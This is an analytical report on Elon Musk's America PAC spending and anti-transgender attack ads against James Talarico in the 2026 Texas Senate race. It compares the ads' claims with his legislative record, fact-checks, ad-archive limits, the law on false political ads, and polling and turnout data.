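Romeo gave the fullest public explanation of Musk's donations. He told The New York Times that America risked becoming "a socialist, woke and borderless country" if Democrats won Congress and key state offices, and that Musk's money gave Republicans "a fighting chance to defy history". Romeo works for America PAC, but he was speaking about gifts to half a dozen groups and had confirmed the amounts for all of them, so his account is probably close to the one Musk wanted to give.

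Musk's comments on the race were mostly about immigration. He formally endorsed Paxton in October. As early voting began, he accused Talarico on X of favoring open borders and mass legalization of immigrants as a way to win "a permanent majority" and end American democracy. Musk had also made up with Trump. Colvin reports that the president gave him the National Medal of Science in early October, a little over a year after their public break. At a conference after the election, however, Musk said "I'm not MAGA".

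Musk's giving fits Romeo's explanation fairly well. Musk supported Republicans running for the Senate, the House, governor and attorney general, as a donor would if he wanted to keep Democrats out of power generally. But three-fifths of the July–September money went to groups working to elect Paxton in Texas, where Musk has his business headquarters. That could reflect a special interest in Texas, but it could equally reflect the size of the state, the closeness of the race and Paxton's shortage of money.

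In an October interview, Talarico accused Musk of wanting "his very own personal United States senator" and of trying to buy a state park in South Texas. In the last days of the campaign, he told voters that Musk wanted the state's land, water and tax dollars. Mesa notes that Talarico offered no evidence of a deal to trade political support for public land, and Abbott said that no vote on a sale was imminent.

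Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, sued for more than 1,000 pages of unredacted communications between the governor's office and Musk. A Travis County judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold, and Abbott's press secretary called the case a "sham lawsuit". If the messages become public, they may show what Musk wanted from the state government. They would be weaker evidence about the Senate race, since a US senator doesn't control state parks or state taxes.

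The Campaign Legal Center's complaint alleges that Trump "corruptly rewarded" Musk for his spending in the 2024 election with power and influence in the new administration, where Musk led the effort to cut federal spending. Porter reports that congressional Democrats have promised to investigate Musk's businesses and his ties to Trump when they take control in January. Musk did receive a powerful post after making large gifts, but this does not establish that he received it in exchange for the money, and it is weak evidence of what he expected from Paxton.

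A donor can also want influence within a party without seeking a particular favor. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an expert on political spending who sees the money as a way of "setting the agenda" as well as winning seats. This would help explain why Musk gave to so many Republican groups, but so would a wish for Republicans to win.

Musk's companies include the AI developer xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026, but none of these filings, statements or news accounts links his spending in Texas to AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) identifies two super PAC networks with the AI industry: Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, and Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive.

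## What the ads said and where they ran

Every America PAC digital ad about Talarico that reporters have quoted attacked him on transgender issues. The two best-documented ads are videos from early September, one about women's sports and one claiming he voted for "taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids". Much less is known about what else the group sent to Texans.

| Date | Format | Message | Call to vote? |
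|---|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Printed material, probably mailers | Not published | Unknown |
| First days of September | Posts on the PAC's X account | Talarico is a radical posing as a moderate | None reported |
| Early September | 15-second video, online and streaming | He voted to let men play women's sports | None in the quoted script |
| Early September | Video of unreported length, online and streaming | He believes in six genders and voted for "sex changes on kids" | None in the quoted lines |
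| By October 12 | An ad running in both Texas and Ohio | Transgender issues and voting | Probably |

### The two September videos

The 15-second video shows a transgender athlete dunking on women on a basketball court. According to Wheeler's *Elon Musk's PAC Reignites Culture War Fight In Battleground Races*, it opens with the question "Tired of grown men dunking on female athletes?", then claims that Talarico voted to let "biological men play women's sports", and ends with "Not fair. Not safe. Not Texas." The quoted script is 24 words long, and a narrator reads 35 or 40 words in 15 seconds, so Wheeler probably left out little or nothing. The quoted script doesn't mention Paxton or tell the viewer to vote.

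The other video packs in more claims. The Advocate's *Elon Musk's PAC makes transgender people its multi-million-dollar midterm target* quotes the narrator as saying that "James Talarico believes there are six genders" and that he voted both for men in women's sports and for the "sex changes". The ads used grainy, high-contrast images and ominous music, according to baum (2026), in *Elon Musk's PAC Drops $100 Million On Anti-Trans Ads Targeting Dems*. (The $100 million in that title is the PAC's reported budget for the whole midterm campaign, not the cost of these ads.)

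America PAC gave a source for the surgery claim. In *The lie dominating Musk's 2026 political ads*, Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) traced it to a March 2026 Fox News article that mentions Talarico's vote against a bill to ban "sex change surgeries for children". Talarico's campaign disputed the ads' account of his record.

The ads' start date is slightly unclear. The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ+ civil rights organization, gave it as September 9 in a statement that day, Sarmiento's *Elon Musk Back to Meddling in American Elections, Unleashing Anti-LGBTQ+ Ad Spending*. But Legum and colleagues count spending on the ads from September 5, and America PAC had already reported paying for digital media against Talarico by then. September 9 is more likely the day the ads drew national attention.

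Accounts also differ on where the ads ran. Axios' *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* places them online and on streaming platforms. Baum lists Google, Instagram, Facebook and "the airwaves", and Wheeler also uses that word. Axios is probably right, because the PAC's early Texas spending went to digital media and printing. The mentions of "airwaves" may come from streaming ads, which look the same as broadcast ads on a television.

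### Mailers, posts on X and ads for Paxton

Most of America PAC's spending on mailers came days before other Republican groups began a wave of television ads against Talarico, according to *Elon Musk super PAC starts spending to boost Ken Paxton in Texas* (Hammann, 2026). The content of the mailers is unknown. The PAC's posts on X in the first days of September, which portrayed Talarico as a radical pretending to be a moderate, may hint at it, since the group presumably used the same arguments in both. But a mailer to a Republican household could just as well have been about Paxton, Trump or the voting deadline.

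America PAC also reported spending in support of Paxton, but press coverage of its ads describes none that praised him. Some of that money may have paid canvassers.

The known positive ads for Paxton came from groups other than America PAC. Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026*, which had analyzed 304 ads in the race by the end of October, features one from Texas PAC that credits him with putting away "predators, traffickers, violent criminals".

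### How much of the campaign was written for Texas?

At about the same time, America PAC launched ads on the same theme against Democratic Senate candidates Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Josh Turek in Iowa and Mary Peltola in Alaska. It soon also targeted Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, accusing him of supporting "sex changes for minors".

| Candidate | Claim about sports or private spaces | Claim about surgery | Local material |
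|---|---|---|---|
| Talarico, Texas | Men in women's sports | "Taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids" | "Six genders"; "Not Texas" |
| Brown, Ohio | Men in women's sports, locker rooms and bathrooms | "Taxpayer-funded sex changes on children" | His defeat in 2024 |
| Turek, Iowa | Men in girls' locker rooms and bathrooms | Tax dollars for "sex change surgeries for children" | His vote on a state funding bill |
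| Peltola, Alaska | A man sharing a bathroom with "your daughter" | Made, but wording not reported | None reported in September |

The PAC made nearly the same surgery claim in each state but cited a different source for it. In Ohio it cited a 2023 interview in which Brown discussed a bill by JD Vance, then a senator, to make gender-transition care for minors a felony. In Iowa it cited Turek's 2025 vote against a bill that funded the state's health and veterans departments and banned Medicaid payments for such surgery. In Texas it cited the Fox News article. The PAC seems to have chosen the accusation first and then searched each candidate's record for support, though the ads alone can't prove that order.

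The images and personal attacks varied more. The 30-second Ohio video shows distressed female athletes at a swimming pool, in a women's bathroom and in locker rooms. It focuses on Brown's loss of his Senate seat two years earlier ("we fired Sherrod Brown") and ends with a call to vote and defeat him again. Talarico had no such defeat, but the "six genders" line was specific to the Texas race. The Advocate notes that it echoed Paxton, who had been presenting Talarico's support for transgender rights as a misreading of Christian values, a pointed attack on a seminarian.

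Even the phrase "Not Texas" may not have been specific to this race, since a later America PAC ad claimed that Peltola "works for liberal billionaires. Not Alaska."

David Weigel, a reporter for Semafor, said in September that every ad he had seen from the PAC so far was about gender. But the group had started in August with digital ads in Maine, Michigan and New Hampshire that urged people to register to vote, some of them simply reminding viewers that their state's race could decide control of the Senate. Political Wire's *elon musk begins pouring money into the midterms* (2026) cites an NBC News review of Meta's ad data for these findings. Texas was not among the states listed, so the transgender ads are the first America PAC digital ads known to have run there.

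### Why ads meant to raise turnout looked like this

Axios reported that America PAC was trying to turn out Republican-leaning voters rather than run a traditional persuasion campaign, and was betting that transgender issues would get them to the polls. Wheeler describes digital ads, mail and door-knocking as parts of the same plan.

A persuasion ad has to reach people who might vote for either candidate and give them a reason to choose one, while a turnout ad goes to people who would almost certainly vote for Paxton if they voted. To find people for a turnout ad, political groups start with the state's voter file, which lists registered voters and the elections each one voted in. Texas doesn't register voters by party, so the groups guess each person's party from consumer data and the primaries that person has voted in. They then select the likely Republicans who voted in 2024 but missed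 earlier midterms.

The group can then upload that list to a platform such as Facebook, which matches the names, email addresses or phone numbers to accounts and shows the ad only to those people. Streaming services can target households in a similar way. A broadcast station sends the same ad to everyone watching, including Talarico's supporters, who might get angry enough to vote. America PAC targeted its registration ads this way in August, sending them to "specific lists of people".

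The turnout plan also helps explain the ads' focus on transgender issues, which otherwise looks odd. Voters in 2026 were mostly worried about the economy, and few named transgender issues as a topic they wanted candidates to discuss. AdImpact, a private firm that tracks political advertising, told Axios that the theme had been much less prominent in other Republican Senate ads up to that point. Voters' priorities would be a reason to choose another subject if the aim were to win over the typical undecided voter. They matter less for a group trying to motivate a selected list of conservatives, who may care about different things from the electorate as a whole.

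Republicans also remembered the Trump campaign's 2024 "Kamala is for they/them" ads, which many believed had badly hurt Kamala Harris. But Wheeler credits that theme with both winning over independents and raising turnout, so an ad's subject doesn't show which of the two its sponsor wanted. The Human Rights Campaign doubted that the theme did much of either, citing its own 2024 post-election poll. In that poll, 64% of voters recalled seeing an anti-transgender ad, but only 4% said that opposition to transgender health care or sports participation had motivated their vote.

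The wording of the Texas videos is weak evidence of a turnout strategy. The Ohio ad includes the line "Make sure you vote this year", but the quoted Talarico scripts only attack him, and a campaign could show the same 15-second videos to undecided voters. The PAC's stated plan and its use of voter lists elsewhere are stronger evidence.

### The contrast with MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, released its first general-election ads in Texas at almost the same time as America PAC's, also on streaming and digital platforms. The ads were about household costs and promoted Paxton. One described his promises to double the child tax credit, give tax breaks for medical expenses and let first-time homebuyers deduct $50,000. America PAC's two videos instead criticized Talarico and, judging by the quoted lines, did not mention Paxton.

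The two approaches could complement each other, with one group appealing to voters worried about prices and the other trying to turn out conservatives who might stay home. None of the reporting shows that the groups planned this division, and it did not last. By October 1, MAGA Inc. was also paying for transgender-themed ads.

### October

The theme in Texas doesn't seem to have changed much by mid-October. On October 12, the conservative site RedState published *Elon Musk's PAC Is Running This Banger of an Ad in Texas* (Christoph, 2026), about an America PAC ad that was also running in Ohio. RedState filed the article under "transgender issues" and "voting campaign", which suggests the PAC had kept its September subject and tied it more directly to turnout, a week before early voting began in Texas. The PAC also seems to have been using the same ad, or nearly the same ad, against two candidates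 by then.

A get-out-the-vote ad from the PAC was poorly received about a week later, even by some on the right. Brett T. (2026) reported the backlash in *Elon Musk's PAC Misses the Mark With Its Get Out the Vote PSA* on Twitchy, another conservative site. It is unclear whether the ad ran in Texas.

America PAC's ads in other states had a broader message. *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop* (Ecarma, 2026) describes ads in Pennsylvania and Michigan that warned of socialism, and Michigan ads that tried to shame people into voting. "You haven't voted yet. We know," the narrator says in one, before warning that the neighbors will know too. This is purely a turnout message, since it makes sense only for someone who already prefers the Republican. The PAC may have run something like it in Texas, but no Texas version is known.

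Talarico's campaign responded with an ad about Musk's money. In the video, posted on October 22, the campaign told Musk that "Texas is not for sale", according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *James Talarico Campaign Ad Targets Elon Musk* (2026).

Most published descriptions of America PAC's Texas ads date from September, many of them from the week the ads launched. The PAC spent most of the money later, so its messaging is least documented for the weeks of heaviest spending.

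### Did America PAC use AI against Talarico?

America PAC used AI-generated material in other races but is not known to have used it in ads about Talarico. Ecarma found that ads for two Pennsylvania House races used AI-generated video of looted shops and streets full of trash, with a tiny label reading "Generated with synthetic media". In Michigan, an AI-generated picture showed a football player in a communist-themed uniform running toward an undefended end zone. In Colorado, the PAC used a doctored image of a House candidate holding a sign that called him a "Radical", with a small-print disclosure that the image "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful".

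The basketball video could show hired actors or come from an AI video generator, and Wheeler's description fits either. A missing AI label would not prove that the video used actors, because states differ in what they require advertisers to disclose.

Texas bans political deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) only in the 30 days before an election. In 2026 that period began on October 4, about a month after the two videos started running.

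Several other groups did make AI ads about Talarico, and it is easy to credit them to the wrong sponsor. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), the fact-checking site PolitiFact identified these:

- In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading his own posts on X. The posts were real.
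- In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, posted six ads with AI-generated content. In one, Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. In another he is a disheveled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary".

The Citizens for Sanity videos are on the same subject as America PAC's ads, and the group posted them on Musk's platform, but PolitiFact's account does not connect them to his PAC. America PAC had not yet reported any spending in the race.

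In a third case, Texas PAC withdrew a fabricated ad about Talarico from Facebook and Meta's other platforms around October 1, within hours of a reporter asking about its accuracy. Raw Story's *MAGA PAC quietly yanks Talarico attack ad after reporter scrutinizes claims* (2026) names Texas PAC in the article, but readers could easily take "MAGA PAC" in the headline to mean Trump's committee or Musk's.

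### What ad archives can't show

Meta's Ad Library, a public database of political ads on Facebook and Instagram, is the best place to look for more of America PAC's Texas ads. It includes each ad with its sponsor, dates, ranges for cost and views, and a rough breakdown of viewers by age, sex and state. It can also show that an advertiser used a list to target an ad, which is how NBC News learned about the August targeting, but not who was on the list. A researcher could find that an ad reached mostly Texas men over 45 and still not know whether it was meant to turn out Republicans who rarely vote or persuade independents who always do.

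Google's Ads Transparency Center provides similar information for YouTube and Google's other services. Information about ads on streaming television is less complete. Much of what the public knows about them comes from AdImpact, which sells access to its full catalogue, although it posts some clips and reporters link to others.

X's public records of political advertising are weaker than Meta's, so finding no paid America PAC ads about Talarico on X would not be good evidence that none ran there. This gap is especially important because Musk owns X. Baum wrote that the PAC's campaign covered "platforms Musk owns and platforms he doesn't", but this could refer to ordinary posts as well as paid ads.

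No official archive covers mail, text messages or the scripts that canvassers read at the door. A copy of the August mailer will become public only if America PAC, or someone in Texas who kept one, releases it.

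## How the ads' claims compare with Talarico's record

Talarico voted against the bills that America PAC's claims about "sex changes" and women's sports seem to be based on. But there is no sign that he voted to spend tax money on transition procedures for children, and Texas Medicaid did not cover the surgery even before the relevant vote. The sports claim is closer to his record, though it presents a vote against a ban as a vote to allow what the bill banned.

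| Claim in the ads | Likely basis | What is accurate | What is misleading or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| He voted for "taxpayer-funded sex changes on kids" | His 2023 vote against SB 14 | He opposed a bill that banned transition surgery for minors and public money for it | No vote to fund the procedures; no mention that he backed a surgery-only ban |
| He "voted to let biological men play women's sports" | Probably his 2023 vote against SB 15 | He opposed a ban on transgender women in women's college sports | No mention that he wanted officials to decide case by case |
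| He "believes there are six genders" | A remark about six biological sexes | He made a remark much like it | "Sexes" became "genders", and he has since backed away from the remark |

### What SB 14 banned, and what Talarico voted for

SB 14 bans gender-transition surgery, puberty blockers (drugs that delay puberty) and hormones for minors in Texas, and prohibits public funding for such treatment. Talarico voted no when the Texas House passed it 87 to 56 in 2023, and it took effect that September. Before the final vote, he supported all 18 amendments that Democrats offered to narrow the bill, none of which passed, according to Newsroom America's *PolitiFact Rates Texas Senate Ad Claim False, Rejects Trump's AI 'Hoax' Comparison* (2026), a summary of PolitiFact's research.

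One of those amendments would have limited the bill to banning transition surgery for minors, so teenagers could have continued to receive puberty blockers and hormones. Legum and colleagues report that Talarico called the bill "overly broad".

Talarico's vote for the amendment suggests he was not fighting to protect surgery in particular. It is weaker evidence that he wanted to ban surgery, because legislators in the minority often vote to soften bills they plan to oppose. The narrower version of the bill never came to a final vote, so his record doesn't show whether he would have supported it.

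*PolitiFact's 'Truth' Meter Mischief in Defending Trans-Booster Talarico in Texas* (Graham, 2026) quotes PolitiFact's Ben Brasch as finding that Talarico also asked for a provision that would have killed the legislation if the state health commission found "high-quality, long-term studies" showing that the treatments were safe and effective. The listed treatments included surgery, so in 2023 Talarico was willing to make the legality of surgery for minors depend on medical evidence, whereas he now supports a ban.

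### Where "taxpayer-funded" came from

The Fox News article that America PAC cited correctly reports that Talarico voted against a ban on surgery for minors. But Legum and colleagues point out that the article never mentions taxpayer funding, so it doesn't support that part of the PAC's claim.

SB 14's clause on public money would have been a better source, but Texas Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, already excluded "sex change operations" for patients of any age. That exclusion would have stayed in place even if Talarico's side had defeated SB 14.

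The clause in SB 14 covered public money in general, so it was broader than the Medicaid rule. Before the law passed, another public source, such as a state-funded hospital, could in principle have paid for part of a minor's treatment. Defeating the bill would have allowed slightly more public funding than passing it did. But Talarico could only have voted for taxpayer-funded procedures if a bill or budget item paid for them, and the PAC cited none.

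### The case for the claim

Graham, who edits the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, makes the best argument for the accusation. He rated Texas PAC's version of it "at least Mostly True" because Talarico voted against a bill that banned surgery for minors and public money for it.

After the amendments failed, House members could ban all three kinds of treatment or none, and Talarico voted against the ban. A Texan who cared more about stopping surgery than keeping hormones available could reasonably hold that vote against him.

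America PAC's wording also helps its case a little. The narrator said "sex changes", not "surgeries", and some people use that phrase for hormone treatment too. Talarico clearly wanted puberty blockers and hormones to stay legal for minors. But most viewers probably take "sex change" to mean an operation, and the article the PAC cited was about operations.

The argument is flawed because a vote against a bill with several provisions doesn't show what a legislator thinks of each one. America PAC's Iowa ad has the same flaw. The bill that Josh Turek opposed also funded the state's veterans department, so an opponent could use the same reasoning to accuse him of voting against veterans.

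Talarico voted against a ban on sex-change surgery for children, and an ad saying only that would have been accurate but incomplete. America PAC went further by presenting his opposition to the ban as support for the procedures and adding a claim about public funding.

### Did he change his position on surgery?

In June 2026 Talarico told a podcast host, "I oppose gender reassignment surgeries for minors." In September, Fox News asked him whether he would support a nationwide ban on them, and he answered, "Absolutely."

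Conservative critics called this a convenient conversion. Daily Caller News Foundation's *James Talarico Conveniently Comes Out Against Child Sex Changes* reports that he had previously described the surgeries as "life-saving health care". He used that phrase at a Pride event in Pflugerville in 2023, but according to Brasch he was talking about what SB 14 would take away from transgender youth. The bill also covered puberty blockers and hormones, which are far more common treatments for minors, so he may not have been referring to surgery at all. But he doesn't appear to have excluded surgery, and the first clear statement against it that his critics and the fact checkers quote is from the campaign.

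An activist whose group ran ads on transgender issues in 2024 made a different complaint, telling The Daily Wire that Talarico's statement did not rule out puberty blockers and hormones. That is true, but the amendment he voted for in 2023 did not rule them out either, which makes him look more consistent.

A third criticism came in October, when *Talarico cozy with LGBT group urging support for child sex changes* (Crozier, 2026) reported that Talarico was partnering with an organization that supports the care he said he opposed. This is weak evidence of his own views, because candidates routinely work with groups whose positions go further than their own.

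The ad described a past vote, so Talarico's later statements cannot show whether it was true. They matter more for judging what viewers were likely to infer, that he would support such procedures in the Senate. When the ad began running, he had been on record against surgery for minors for about three months.

### "Voted to let biological men play women's sports"

Neither the quoted script of the basketball video nor Wheeler names a bill. The most likely candidate is SB 15, a 2023 law on college sports, because the narrator complains about "grown men", which fits college athletes better than the schoolchildren covered by a bill that Talarico fought in 2021.

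SB 15 banned colleges from letting transgender athletes compete on teams that didn't match their sex assigned at birth, according to *Texas Dem. Senate Candidate Talarico Clarifies He Still Opposes Statewide Ban* (Baum, 2026). It also allowed anyone to sue a public college they believed had broken this rule. Talarico voted against the bill but, by his own account, supported an amendment that would have let education and sports officials decide "on an athlete by athlete, sport by sport basis".

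"Voted to let" is a loose but not absurd description of that vote. If SB 15 had failed, state law would not have stopped a college from putting a transgender woman on a women's team, so a vote against the ban was in effect a vote to leave the practice legal. The funding claim differs mainly in that defeating SB 14 would not have made taxpayers pay for anything.

The wording leaves out his alternative, under which officials could still have excluded an athlete who had an unfair advantage or put others at risk. "Biological men" is the PAC's term for transgender women. Together with the pictures of "grown men" dunking, it could suggest that any man might have joined a women's team.

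Talarico's words at the time support the ad's general impression better than the vote does. In May 2021 he urged the House Public Education Committee to reject the school sports bill, telling colleagues that "you can't compromise with hate" (Guo, 2026, *In 2026 election, James Talarico moderates on some issues*). That year he also said, "Some things are more important than perfectly fair competition in sports." He compared the arguments for excluding transgender athletes with those once used to keep Black athletes out of professional sports.

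On September 9, 2026, Talarico told Fox News that he would oppose transgender athletes playing in girls' sports "if it risks safety or fairness". Guo (2026), in *James Talarico reverses stance on trans student-athletes*, called this a reversal and said it seemed to be the first time he had taken the position himself, though a campaign spokesperson had recently written much the same.

At a Texas Tribune event on September 24, the moderator asked Talarico how the statement fit with his vote on SB 15. He replied that his position was "exactly the same" and said he had opposed the bill because it was a blanket ban with no room for nuance.

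Talarico has a point about SB 15, because the amendment he describes and his answer to Fox News would both make an athlete's place on a team depend on safety and fairness. That answer is much harder to reconcile with his 2021 argument that other things mattered more than fairness. Guo also reports that his supporters defended the shift as necessary in a conservative state, which suggests that they thought his position had changed.

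Talarico doesn't deny casting the vote the narrator described, so the dispute has limited relevance to judging the ad.

### "Six genders"

According to The Advocate, Talarico said that scientists recognize as many as six biological sexes. America PAC's narrator changed "sexes" to "genders".

Sex usually refers to physical traits such as chromosomes and anatomy, while gender usually refers to identity or social role. Replacing "sexes" with "genders" therefore turned the claim about six sexes, which was presumably about rare chromosomal variations, into one about identity. The change probably did Talarico little extra harm, because many viewers would have found either version strange.

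The word "believes" is also doubtful. During the campaign, Talarico described this and other past comments as "cringey" and said they had "missed the mark". That is not quite the same as saying this one was false, so he may still hold some version of the view. Paxton nicknamed him "six-gender Jimmy", and the Fox News correspondent Brooke Taylor opened the September 9 interview with the remark (Bonilla, 2026, *The Most Interesting Moments of James Talarico's Fox News Interview*).

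### How far PolitiFact's "False" rating applies to America PAC

On September 24, PolitiFact rated "False" the claim that Talarico "supported using taxpayer dollars for sex change surgeries on young children". The claim came from an ad by Texas PAC, not America PAC.

PolitiFact noted that the ad relied on Talarico's vote against SB 14, which covered much more than surgery, and that he had voted to narrow the bill to surgery alone. It also cited his statements that he opposed surgery for minors and supported a national ban. It added that such surgery is extremely rare, that no medical guidelines support it for young children, and that any transition care for a minor requires a parent's consent.

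The points about Talarico's vote and statements apply equally to America PAC's ad, since both groups relied on the same vote. The point about young children applies less well. Texas PAC's ad paired words about surgery with a picture of a child who looked about seven or eight, according to *This Republican Super PAC Attack Ad is Lying to You* (Burns, 2026). America PAC's ad said "kids", which includes 17-year-olds, and "sex changes", which is vaguer than "surgeries".

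America PAC's version is worse in another respect. Its wording, "voted for," makes a claim that can be checked against voting records, and neither PAC has pointed to a vote in favor of funding. The other PAC's "supported" can describe an attitude, and people can disagree about whether a vote reveals one.

Legum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Harvard researchers that found "little to no utilization" of such surgery among transgender minors in the United States. Its rarity affects how much the issue should matter to voters, but not whether either ad was true, because a politician can support something that seldom happens.

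FactCheck.org's *Republican Ads Distort the Facts in Claiming Democratic Support for 'Sex Changes'* (2026) reached a similar conclusion to PolitiFact's on October 12. Like PolitiFact, it examined Texas PAC's ad and noted Talarico's vote for the surgery-only amendment. Its search of AdImpact's database found more than 200 ads since August 1 containing the words "sex change" in races across the country, with over $100 million spent on them.

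After discussing ads from America PAC, Texas PAC and MAGA Inc. together, Legum wrote that PolitiFact had rated "this attack" false. That fairly describes the accusation the ads share, but PolitiFact rated only Texas PAC's wording. The fact check that directly addresses America PAC's Texas ad is by Legum and colleagues. They write with open dislike of Musk's politics, but they base their case on the House journal, the text of the amendment and the Fox News article, all of which readers can check.

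### America PAC's silence

America PAC doesn't seem to have responded publicly to any of this. The closest thing to an official defense came from Republican National Committee spokesperson Hunter Lovell, who told PolitiFact that Democrats were "defending child gender mutilation" and letting boys into girls' locker rooms and sports. In the statement, which PBS carried, Lovell explained why Republicans chose the subject but didn't identify a vote by Talarico for public funding.

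### Are false political ads legal?

Federal election law requires a super PAC to identify itself in its ads, but not to describe an opponent's record truthfully. Federal rules against deceptive advertising apply to commerce and don't cover claims about candidates.

The First Amendment is the main reason false claims in political ads are hard to outlaw. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements have no constitutional protection. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio law against false statements in political campaigns.

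A candidate can still sue for defamation, but the standard is very hard to meet. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If Talarico had sued over the funding claim, America PAC could have pointed to SB 14's clause on public money as a reason for believing its ad. His case over the sports claim would have been even weaker.

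The Texas election code's chapter on political advertising, which PolitiFact consulted for its review of AI-generated ads, mostly deals with disclosing who paid for an ad and not misrepresenting its source. The state's deepfake ban applies to fabricated video, so it wouldn't cover a misleading sentence about a real vote.

Television stations have to run a candidate's own ads uncensored, but they may refuse a super PAC's ads, and campaigns sometimes send them legal letters asking them to refuse. That option was of limited use against America PAC, whose Texas ads ran mainly online and on streaming services.

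Online companies set their own rules. Meta once sent ads to independent fact checkers, including PolitiFact, and rejected those they found false. It ended that program in the United States in 2025, so a "False" rating no longer keeps an ad off Facebook or Instagram. Google has long prohibited demonstrably false claims that could undermine participation or trust in an election, such as a wrong voting date. It has generally not judged claims about a candidate's record.

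Press attention may have stopped at least one ad that the rules did not. The Texas PAC ad that disappeared from Meta's platforms around October 1 accused Talarico of wanting to jail parents who refused surgery for their children. Its only citation was a 2019 newspaper article about a child custody bill, which had nothing to do with surgery or criminal charges. Legum doesn't report who took the ad down, but it went inactive so soon after his questions that the PAC probably withdrew it to avoid a story. Nothing suggests that Meta enforced a policy. America PAC, by contrast, was still paying for ads on transgender issues in Texas weeks after critical coverage of its ads began on September 9.

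## Whether the ads affected the vote

America PAC's ads almost certainly did not come close to changing who won. Talarico's margin was about 1.2 million votes, and published experiments suggest that a campaign of this size would move thousands of votes, or perhaps 100,000 on very generous assumptions. It is much harder to say whether the ads helped Paxton a little, did nothing or lost him votes, because nobody outside the PAC can compare Texans who got its ads with similar Texans who didn't.

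### The result and the turnout

Talarico beat Paxton by 55.1% to 43%, according to *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton* (Radcliffe, 2026). In the full count, he received 5,447,080 votes to Paxton's 4,250,704, a margin of 1,196,376. Texas results become official only after certification. Votebeat's *Texas elections aren't official until they get certified. Here's how it works* (2026) describes this as a routine process that typically takes weeks. Published totals for all votes cast still differ by about 3,500, far too few to matter here.

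About 9.9 million people voted, or 51% of the state's 19.2 million registered voters. Turnout was about 46% in the 2022 midterms and 53% in 2018.

| Election in Texas | Republican votes | Democratic votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, US Senate (Cruz v. O'Rourke) | 4.26 million | 4.05 million |
| 2022, attorney general (Paxton v. Garza) | 4.28 million | 3.50 million |
| 2024, president (Trump v. Harris) | 6.39 million | 4.84 million |
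| 2026, US Senate (Paxton v. Talarico) | 4.25 million | 5.45 million |

Paxton got almost exactly as many votes as he had in 2022, although nearly 1.9 million more people voted. Talarico got about 600,000 more votes than Kamala Harris got in Texas in 2024, although turnout is normally much higher in presidential years.

### Did the Republicans America PAC wanted turn out?

America PAC said it aimed to turn out Trump supporters who often skip midterms. Paxton received two-thirds as many votes as Trump did in 2024, so many of Trump's voters stayed home or voted for someone else. Republican candidates for the US House together received 4.59 million votes across the state, more than Paxton but 1.8 million fewer than Trump.

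Ted Cruz, the state's other senator, thought turnout was part of the problem. In a post-election podcast that Radcliffe quotes, he said evangelical Christians hadn't shown up with "the same numbers and fervor" as before. He also listed blue-collar voters, farmers and ranchers, young people and Hispanic voters among the groups Republicans had lost. This is one politician's impression, but it doesn't suggest that a turnout drive succeeded.

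The state's voter file will provide better evidence. A researcher could check how many of the people who voted in 2024 but not in 2022 voted again in 2026, though the file doesn't show which of them were Republicans. Even a high return rate wouldn't show that America PAC brought them out, since Texas PAC, the Trump campaign's allies and the excitement of a close race could have done so.

Much less is public about the PAC's canvassing than about its ads. Mesa reports that the PAC built a field campaign in Texas that the Republican Party depended on to get its voters to the polls. America PAC doesn't seem to have published how many Texans its canvassers visited or spoke to. Any such count would need checking, because The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the PAC's own systems had flagged about a quarter of its recent door-knocks in Arizona and Nevada as potentially fraudulent.

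America PAC could have measured its effect by withholding ads and visits from a random part of its target list, then checking the voter file. Campaigns do this fairly often but rarely publish the results.

### What the polls showed before and after the ads

Birenbaum and Guo (2026) note in *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* that Talarico led the polling average for months before the election. Polls by the same organization are the most useful to compare, because pollsters choose and weight their samples differently. America PAC's first mailers were dated August 20, and its digital ads began around September 5.

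| Pollster | Before the digital ads | September, after they began | Last poll in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College | Paxton +1 (August 9–10) | Talarico +1 (September 12–14) | Talarico +2 (October 31–November 1) |
| Texas Southern University | Talarico +2 (July 27–30) | Talarico +1 (September 15–19) | Talarico +2 (October 21–25) |
| ReconMR/Siena | Talarico +4 (July 27–30) | Talarico +6 (September 8–11) | Talarico +4 (October 5–8) |
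| Texas Public Opinion Research (Democratic) | Talarico +6 (August 21–24) | Talarico +5 (September 19–22) | Talarico +4 (October 15–18) |
| Beacon/Shaw, registered voters | Talarico +3 (July 23–27) | Talarico +7 (September 24–28) | Talarico +6 (October 15–19) |

Across the five series, Talarico's lead averaged 2.8 points before the digital ads, 4.0 points in September and 3.6 points at the end. These averages show no sign of a large shift toward Paxton.

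These polls are too imprecise to show a small shift. In a poll of 1,000 people, the sampling error on a candidate's lead is about six points either way, and the error on the change in the lead between two such polls is more than eight. Comparing Emerson's August and September polls would therefore reveal an effect from America PAC's ads only if it were very large. Averaging several polls reduces the error, but it can't separate the ads' effect from that of everything else that happened in September, including the Republican convention in Dallas and the start of Texas PAC's much larger television campaign.

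Averaging the polls also didn't remove their error. The final averages put Talarico ahead by about 3.3 points, and he won by 12.1. That gap of nearly nine points is larger than almost any effect an ad campaign could plausibly have, so it isn't useful evidence about the ads.

### Why the result can't isolate one group's ads

Ad spending in the race passed $500 million, according to AdImpact figures in Mahajan (2026), *Live Texas election results*. America PAC's $11.2 million is about 2% of that, though the total includes the primaries. A Texan who saw one of America PAC's videos had probably also seen Texas PAC make nearly the same accusation on television, and Talarico's side respond with its own material.

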